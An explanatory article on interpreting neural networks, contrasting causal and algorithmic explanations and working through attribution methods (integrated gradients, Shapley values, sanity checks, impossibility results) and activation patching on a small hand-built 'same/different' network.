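# Explaining a Neural Network's Output by Its Causes and by Its Algorithm

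## Two ways to explain a network's output

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of simple steps. In image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots, software converts an input such as a picture or a sentence into numbers, the network transforms them, and the software turns the result into a label or words. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the network's internal settings by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The people who trained a network can therefore list every multiplication and addition behind an answer without knowing why the network gave that answer rather than another.

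A causal explanation of a network's output identifies the inputs, or the numbers inside the network, whose change would have changed the output. An algorithmic explanation states the rule or procedure that the network carries out and derives the output from it. Suppose a calculator shows 12 after someone keys in 7 + 5. A causal explanation is that the person pressed 5, since pressing 6 would have given 13. An algorithmic explanation is that the calculator adds the two numbers. Both are correct, but knowing that the calculator adds helps someone predict the result of 8 + 9, while knowing the effect of the 5 key helps a technician diagnose a sticky keypad.

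Researchers who look inside networks pursue both kinds of explanation, often under the single name "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, defines its narrowest technical sense as the search for causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, where a mechanism is a function from causes to effects. The definition that caught on came from the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Source code is an algorithm, so researchers who follow this definition are looking for an algorithm. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current research under the label seldom mentions causality.

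### Layers, weights and activations

In the notation of the textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network of depth three computes

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

Each of the three functions is a layer. A layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and produces another vector, which becomes the input to the next layer. Each number that a layer produces is the output of one unit, or neuron. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers.

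A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Without that last step extra layers would be pointless, because a linear function of a linear function is just another linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A negative sum becomes 0 and a positive sum passes through unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. More generally, an activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of a network holds while the network processes one input. Activations vary with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

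The language models behind chatbots are transformers, a more elaborate kind of network built from the same basic parts. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, the transformer then applies a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for the plain layered network described above.) Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running total at each token's position, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far, is called the residual stream.

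An attention layer consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel and move information between positions. For a given token, a head computes how much weight to put on each token up to that point, takes a weighted sum of vectors that it extracts from those tokens' residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the given token's stream. Separate sets of weights determine where a head gets information from and what information it moves. An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

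GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 such blocks. In a model like this, "an activation" can mean the value of one neuron in one MLP layer, the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream at one position. It will matter a good deal which of these an explanation is about.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

To say that an activation caused an output, one needs a definition of "caused" that applies to arithmetic. The usual one comes from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with a function for each variable that fixes its value from the values of certain others, its parents. Variables without parents get their values from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

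Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the flame and the meat each take a value from 0 to 3. If the gas is connected (1), the knob is on high (3), someone presses the igniter (1) and there is meat on the grill (1), then the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done (3).

An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. In the model, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. Solving again gives Meat cooked = 1, meaning the meat is rare. The gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame, and an intervention affects only what is downstream.

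A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under some condition that did not hold, such as "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare." The model makes this true, because intervening to set the flame low makes the meat rare. It does not support the reverse, "if the meat had been rare, the flame would have been low", because overriding the equation for the meat does not change the flame. Many philosophers since David Lewis in the 1970s have tried to define causation through such conditionals, so that c caused e if e would not have occurred without c. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version of the idea. Backups are one well-known problem. If two people press two igniters at once, the flame would still have lit if only one of them had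 pressed, so by the simple definition neither person lit it.

A neural network already fits the definition of a causal model. The variables are the inputs, the activations and the output, and the function for each unit is its weighted sum followed by its activation function. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, likewise treats a network's whole computation as its full causal graph. Networks are unusually convenient for causal research because a researcher can read and overwrite any activation exactly, as many times as needed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them in this respect with brains, economies and the weather.

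They also point out that in an obvious sense the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since the weights and activation functions account for everything it does. People still lack a description they can follow, and it is difficult to write one without producing what the same paper calls "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection to the network's internal workings.

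### A network small enough to solve by hand

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) construct a thirteen-variable network that is well suited to comparing the two kinds of account. It performs a task from psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. Psychologists have used the task to study abstract thought in infants and animals because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons so far have not managed it.

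In the network the objects are just 0s and 1s. Four inputs form two pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Units h₁ and h₂ cannot both be above 0, since one holds the positive part of a difference and the other the positive part of its negative. Their sum is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|. Likewise h₃ + h₄ = d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer combines these sums:

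g₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), g₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), g₃ = d₁, g₄ = d₂

The output unit adds g₁ and g₂, which together make |d₁ − d₂|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two:

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output above 0 means "different", and an output of 0 means "same". The sixteen possible inputs fall into four cases of four inputs each.

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
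|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | different |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | different |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 | 0 | same |

The last two output weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the bottom row would come to 1.98 and the network would get it wrong. (The minus signs appear in the output formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues print for a larger version of the network, which has shapes in place of 0s and 1s.) The weights are −0.99 because a weight of exactly −1 would cancel the signal in the two middle rows and leave every output at 0.

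For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair's values are equal, so h₁ and h₂ in the first hidden layer are both 0. In the second pair, x₄ exceeds x₃ by 1, so h₃ is 0 and h₄ is 1. The second hidden layer is then (0, 1, 0, 1), and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is "different".

A causal explanation of why the network answered "different" is that the fourth hidden unit, h₄, fired. One can check this by rerunning the network on the same input with h₄ set to 0 and letting the later layers run as usual. The first hidden layer is then all zeros, y falls to 0, and the answer changes to "same".

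An algorithmic explanation of the output is that the first pair matches and the second does not. This explanation relies on a general rule, which Geiger, Harding and Icard write as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they are not. One gate compares x₁ with x₂ and outputs B₁. Another compares x₃ with x₄ and outputs B₂. The last compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs C, where 1 stands for "same". On (1, 1, 0, 1) the circuit gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Each of these values has a counterpart in the network. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C is 1 when y is 0.

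The same two kinds of explanation apply to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider a model that continues the sequence A B A B A with B. One can point to particular attention heads, some of which locate an earlier A while others attend to the token that came after it. Or one can state a rule, "find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed". Some researchers now favour a stricter standard, under which even this is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another one.

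### What the example leaves open

"h₄ fired" is only one of several possible causes of the answer. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), flipping any one of the four inputs also changes the answer. So does setting h₁ to 1, so h₁'s being inactive mattered as much as h₄'s being active. In the second hidden layer, g₂ and g₄ are both 1. Setting g₂ to 0 changes the answer to "same", but setting g₄ to 0 raises y from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the answer at "different". Whether g₄ was a cause therefore depends on whether one wants to explain the value of y or the answer. Some interventions also put the network into a state that no input could produce. For example, setting h₃ to 1 while h₄ is also 1 doubles y to 0.02, but it is unclear whether this has any bearing on how the network normally works.

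In a transformer the list is far longer, and researchers debate what the items should be. Mueller and colleagues review the candidates, including whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A single neuron is easy to find and overwrite, but many properties that people can name do not correspond to single neurons.

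A rule can give the correct outputs without being the one the network uses. The rule "count the 1s among the four inputs and answer 'different' if the count is odd" agrees with the network on all sixteen inputs without comparing any pairs. For example, (1, 1, 0, 1) contains three 1s, and the answer is "different". Comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then comparing the results, also gives the right answer every time. Inputs and outputs alone therefore can't show which rule the network uses. The network's internal structure favours the rule about the original pairs, because h₁ and h₂ depend only on x₁ and x₂, and no unit holds a count of the 1s.

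This verdict comes easily because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights by hand. Training produces nothing so tidy. *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* includes a network with two hidden units for the function "if x then y else z", and a person can write down weights for it in which each unit has a plain meaning, such as ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y both are. In one training run the first unit came out instead as

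ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74).

The trained network is accurate to within 1%, but according to the textbook, it is difficult to explain why even a network this small works. When Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs, its weights also gave no indication of whether it followed the rule with three comparisons. To find out, they needed to intervene on the network and the rule in matching ways and compare the results, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

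The two explanations support different predictions. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the network again outputs "different", but this time h₃ fires and h₄ does not. The rule covers this case without any change, while the explanation "h₄ fired" does not. But the rule has limits that can be found only by examining the weights. The formula for y accepts any numbers, and for the input (1000, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal, it gives 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01. The network therefore outputs "different", although the answer under the rule is "same".

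Mueller and colleagues don't see the two explanations as competing, because they take "algorithm" to mean more or less a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise treat explanation by computation as a kind of causal explanation. On this view, "the second pair does not match" describes a cause, as "h₄ fired" does, but a coarser one that covers the activity of both h₃ and h₄. Some philosophers of computation, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is causal.

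## Assigning credit to inputs

The most common causal accounts of a network's output give each input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. They leave out the hidden layers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. In a language model, the inputs are tokens. If the highest scores for a chest X-ray fall on a watermark in the corner, the classifier has probably learned to use clues about the hospital rather than the condition of the lungs.

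Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values are three standard ways to compute such scores. Geiger and colleagues built a network, here called the equality network, that compares two pairs of 0s and 1s. It is small enough that all three scores can be worked out by hand. Its output y is 0.01 ("different") on the input (1, 1, 0, 1) and 0 ("same") on (0, 0, 0, 0).

### Gradient times input

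The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay put. In a linear model such as y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradients are just the coefficients, 3 and 2. People who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by the value of its input to see where a prediction came from. Gradient times input does the same for a network:

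score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

In the equality network at (1, 1, 0, 1), the only active unit in the first hidden layer is h₄ = x₄ − x₃. A small rise in h₄ raises g₂ by the same amount, which increases y. It also raises g₄, which subtracts 0.99 times as much from y. So y rises at 0.01 times the rate of h₄, and the gradient is 0.01 for x₄ and −0.01 for x₃.

Units h₁ and h₂ both receive a sum of exactly 0, where the slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient is undefined. Software usually takes the slope there to be 0, which makes the gradients for x₁ and x₂ both 0. Any other fixed value gives the same result, since the effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives a score of 0.01 for x₄ and 0 for the other inputs.

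The zeros are misleading. The gradient for x₃ is not 0, but multiplying it by the input's value of 0 gives 0. The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 0 because y is at a sharp peak, where moving x₁ by 0.006 in either direction lowers y to 0 and changes the answer.

Gradients fail in a more familiar way where a function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

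### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy is to collect gradients along a route instead of at one point. The route starts at a baseline, an input chosen to stand for the absence of information, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input, so that all the inputs change together and in proportion. The score for input i is the average gradient along the way times the distance that the input moved:

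IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the route covered. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For the function that flattens out, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

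The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Each score is therefore a share of this difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of the scores.

Integrated gradients has other properties that its inventors wanted on principle. An input that has no effect on the function's output gets a score of 0. The scores are also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of each network's scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that linearity is useful when the outputs of several models are combined into one prediction. Many curved paths from the baseline would also give these properties, but only the straight line always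 treats interchangeable inputs alike.

Another property, implementation invariance, bears directly on the difference between causal and algorithmic accounts. It requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they compute it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, for lacking this property. But scores with this property cannot be used to determine which procedure a network follows. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they leave open how inputs interact and what logic the network employs.

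In the equality network, the route from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 1) passes through the points (α, α, 0, α). Along this route, the first pair stays equal, y grows as 0.01α, and the gradient for x₄ stays at 0.01. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.01 to x₄ and 0 to the other inputs, the same result as gradient times input.

This result depends heavily on the baseline. The network also outputs 0, meaning "same", on (1, 1, 1, 1), so that input would be an equally good baseline. It differs from (1, 1, 0, 1) only in x₃, so using it gives x₃ the full 0.01 and x₄ nothing. Black is a conventional baseline for pictures, but it gives no credit to black pixels, for the same reason that x₃ got none from a baseline of zeros.

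### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. The idea is to let the participants join one at a time, credit each with the change that their arrival makes, and average over every possible order of arrival. For a network the participants are inputs. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and there are n inputs, the score for input i is

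φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley values are complete and linear, treat interchangeable inputs alike, and give 0 to any input that never makes a difference. They are the only scores for such a game with all four properties.

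If absent inputs to the equality network are set to 0, adding x₃ never changes y, because x₃ is already 0. Of the other three inputs, the first to be added raises y from 0 to 0.01, the second lowers it to 0, and the third raises it back to 0.01. Each of these three comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets a credit of (0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0033.

A network can't run with an input missing, so each absent input needs a replacement value. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, typically averages over values from the training data. If we average over all sixteen input combinations of the equality network, the average y stays at 0.005 until the last input is added and fixes y. Each input comes last a quarter of the time, so all four, including x₃, get a score of 0.00125. We could instead draw the absent inputs only from data that match the present ones.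 According to work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), this can give large scores to inputs that the model does not use at all.

Shapley values are also slow to compute. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many to try every order, so software samples a few orders or blocks out groups of pixels. Shapley values can disagree with integrated gradients even on simple functions. Take min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

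### What question each score answers

As the previous section showed, flipping any single input of (1, 1, 0, 1) changes the answer to "same". None of the scores computed with a baseline of zeros reflects this.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all 0s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all 1s | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
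| Shapley values, absent inputs set to 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.01 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs averaged | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| Fall in y when this input alone is flipped | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The rows measure different things. Gradient times input estimates how far y would fall if an input went to 0 and the slopes stayed the same. Integrated gradients divides up the change in y as all the inputs move together from the baseline. x₁ and x₂ rise in step, so they stay equal along the way and neither gets any credit. A Shapley value is the average difference an input makes to y when it is added to a random selection of the others. Only the last row measures the counterfactual effect of changing this input alone.

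Completeness rules out the last row as an attribution, because four inputs each make a difference of 0.01 but the attributions must sum to only 0.01.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation to AI. Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation that correctly gives the output for the actual input and for at least one changed input that produces a different output. "x₄ scored 0.01" is not such a generalisation, so readers have to supply their own. Buijsman cites a user study by Chromik and colleagues in which people inferred their own generalisations from Shapley values and usually got them wrong.

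The scores also do not help to choose between algorithms. The Shapley values above depend only on y at inputs made of 0s and 1s, so a network that computed the same outputs by counting the 1s would have the same Shapley values.

### Sanity checks

By 2018 there were dozens of attribution methods for images, and people often judged them by whether the heat maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this could be badly misleading. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. The paper proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network.

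In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

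Plain gradients changed substantially under both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit, any background pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 for every network, just as x₃ did in the equality network.

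Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could produce such failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with a known right answer. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the correct photograph.

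Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that a method can fail on one task and pass on another. They do not dispute that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to choose between methods, since both methods they tried passed it.

Researchers still use the tests as a minimum requirement. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, includes them among its evaluation methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation to check the maps of a new image classifier.

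### Impossibility theorems

A map can depend on the network and still mislead people about it. Suppose someone sees only the scores and must decide between two claims about the model, for example that raising a certain input slightly would increase the output, or that it would decrease it. If they guess without using the scores, the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true and the chance of rejecting it when the second is true add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that with any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, no way of reading the scores guarantees a higher sum.

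The case of a single input shows why. Completeness forces the score to be F(x) − F(x′), whatever the function does between the baseline x′ and the actual input x. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, the function may have risen steadily, or it may have risen to 2 and now be falling. The score is 1 either way, but raising the input increases the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score must be what it would be for that input alone.

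The proof assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, which includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. ReLU networks can represent all of these piecewise linear functions. But the guarantee concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores had predicted it.

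SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The image test was severe because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people read heat maps by region.

For example, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 in the equality network, although changing x₁ changes the answer. Mistakes of this kind can matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

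They propose instead choosing the question first, then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. For the equality network, four runs show the effect of flipping any one input.

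*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, on ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs are strongly correlated, one model may rely more on the first while an equally accurate model relies more on the second. A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

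### Deletion and insertion tests

Most current work evaluates attribution methods with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes inputs in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts with the inputs removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

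The great advantage of these tests over judging by eye is that they check a ranking against real interventions. But they check only one sequence of interventions, and "removed" needs a definition just as "absent" did. In the equality network, let removal mean setting an input to 0. Removing x₄, then x₁, then x₂ takes y from 0.01 to 0, then to 0.01, then to 0. Any other order of those three gives the same curve, so the test cannot determine which of them deserves more credit. Removing x₃ does nothing, so a method can score worse for ranking it highly, even though flipping x₃ changes the answer.

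Sundararajan and colleagues further objected in 2017 that an image with missing pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated this effect from the effects of a bad model or a bad attribution method.

### Outputs that take many steps

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. When a model works through an arithmetic problem before answering, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through the intermediate steps. Older methods miss this indirect effect because they score only the prompt's direct effect on each token of the answer and add up the results.

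CAGE, a method that Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced, includes it. At each step an ordinary attribution method scores all the earlier text, usually sentence by sentence. CAGE replaces negative scores with 0, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and treats them as links from earlier sentences to later ones. It then multiplies the links along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. (Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph, a name that other researchers use for graphs of learned features inside a network.)

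Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes a line of working before its answer. P gets 0.8 of the credit for the working and Q gets 0.2. For the answer, P gets 0.1 of the credit directly, Q gets 0.3 and the working gets 0.6. If we count only direct links, Q gets three times as much credit for the answer as P. Adding the path through the working gives P a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

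Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scoring on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using five underlying attribution methods. CAGE did better in all 80 deletion comparisons in their main results, with average improvements of 11% on two retrieval and question-answering datasets and 16% on maths problems. They also added irrelevant sentences to the maths problems and measured how evenly the credit covered the relevant ones. CAGE scored better in 17 of 20 comparisons, though this measure assumes that the model used the sentences a person would use.

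Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the method treats influence as linear and discards negative influence, because signed scores became unstable when multiplied along paths. They present it as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a description of the model's internal computation. In the equality network, the second input to arrive always cancels the effect of the first, and discarding negative effects would leave that cancellation out of the explanation.

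*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that reason about pictures. Its method, VTRACE, also sums every path, with a factor that sets the weight of longer ones. In one example, the crucial evidence was an officer's cap. Direct scoring ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest path ranked it 51st, and summing all paths ranked it 2nd.

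They also found that existing methods rank words far above image patches. VTRACE corrects for this by measuring how much the log-probability of the response drops when it blanks out the image, the text or both. With only two participants, exact Shapley values are cheap:

image's share = ½ × [drop without image + (drop without both − drop without text)]

VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and lowered the deletion score by 18.0% in a comparison with seven other methods on six benchmarks, where words and patches were ranked together.

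### Training a model on the inputs used to test it

Walker and Ewetz delete a sentence by overwriting it with end-of-sequence tokens, and Yuan and colleagues blank out an image with padding. Ordinary language models are unlikely to treat either as missing information, so the objection from 2017 still applies. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose addressing it by changing the model instead of the test. Adebayo, who led the work on sanity checks, is a coauthor.

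The model Steerling-8B is trained to restore text after a special mask token has replaced a random share of it, anywhere from none to all. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here". We can then define a token's score as the change in the output when the mask replaces it, and the model has been trained on inputs of that kind. A mask also avoids the problem with x₃ in the equality network, where 0 represented both a real value and the absence of one.

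Steerling-8B has other constraints designed to make it interpretable. It scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The training does not remove every difficulty. Steerling-8B computes its displayed scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from mask to token as covered by training, but masking during training produces only the two endpoints, not the blends between them where the gradients are computed. The scores also remain complete and linear, so a score of zero still does not guarantee that a token made no difference. Masking the token and running the model again shows directly whether the token mattered, but requires one extra run per token.

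## Replacing internal activations to find causes

To find causes inside a network rather than among its inputs, researchers overwrite an activation and see how the output changes. The most common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

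1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". Software saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but software overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Later layers run as usual.

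If the patched run produces "Paris", the component carried something that matters for the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer, attention head or neuron that interests them. To compare the results they need a metric, and Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

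An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The probability of "Paris" is a worse metric because it is already close to 0 in the corrupted run and can hardly fall further, so it can hide components that push against the right answer.

### The contrast decides which cause appears

In the equality network, one possible clean input is (1, 1, 0, 1), which has the answer "different". Changing either pair gives a corrupted input with the answer "same".

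| Corrupted input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Answer | After restoring h₁ | After restoring h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | same | same | different |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | same | different | same |

When the input is compared with (1, 1, 0, 0), restoring the fourth hidden unit has an effect of 1 and restoring the first has none. When it is compared with (1, 0, 0, 1), the first unit has an effect of 1 and the fourth has none, because h₄ is 1 in both runs and restoring it changes nothing. The network follows the same rule in every run, but patching explains why the output differs between two inputs, so the cause it finds depends on which two are compared.

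In language models, the components that patching finds also depend on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that detect the language. Patching misses any component that treats both prompts alike, however much the answer depends on it. With prompts about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, for example, it misses any component that recognises that the answer should be a country.

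### Restoring a value and breaking it

Denoising patches a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising does the reverse, patching a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep that behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate the difference between restoring and corrupting activations. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still produces the output.

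The equality network shows both kinds of disagreement at once if the corrupted input is (0, 1, 1, 0). Neither pair matches in this input, and y is 0. Three hidden units have different values than in the clean run, where y is 0.01.

| Unit | Clean value | Corrupted value | y after restoring it | y after corrupting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 (different) | 0 (same) |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 (different) | 0.02 (different) |
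| h₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 (same) | 0 (same) |

The clean value of h₂ is both sufficient and necessary, that of h₃ is only sufficient, and that of h₄ is only necessary. Patching h₃ and h₄ together doesn't change the answer in either direction. This follows from the rule, because the second pair is unequal on both inputs. Patching only one of the two units leaves them either both at 0, as they would be if the second pair matched, or both at 1, which no input produces.

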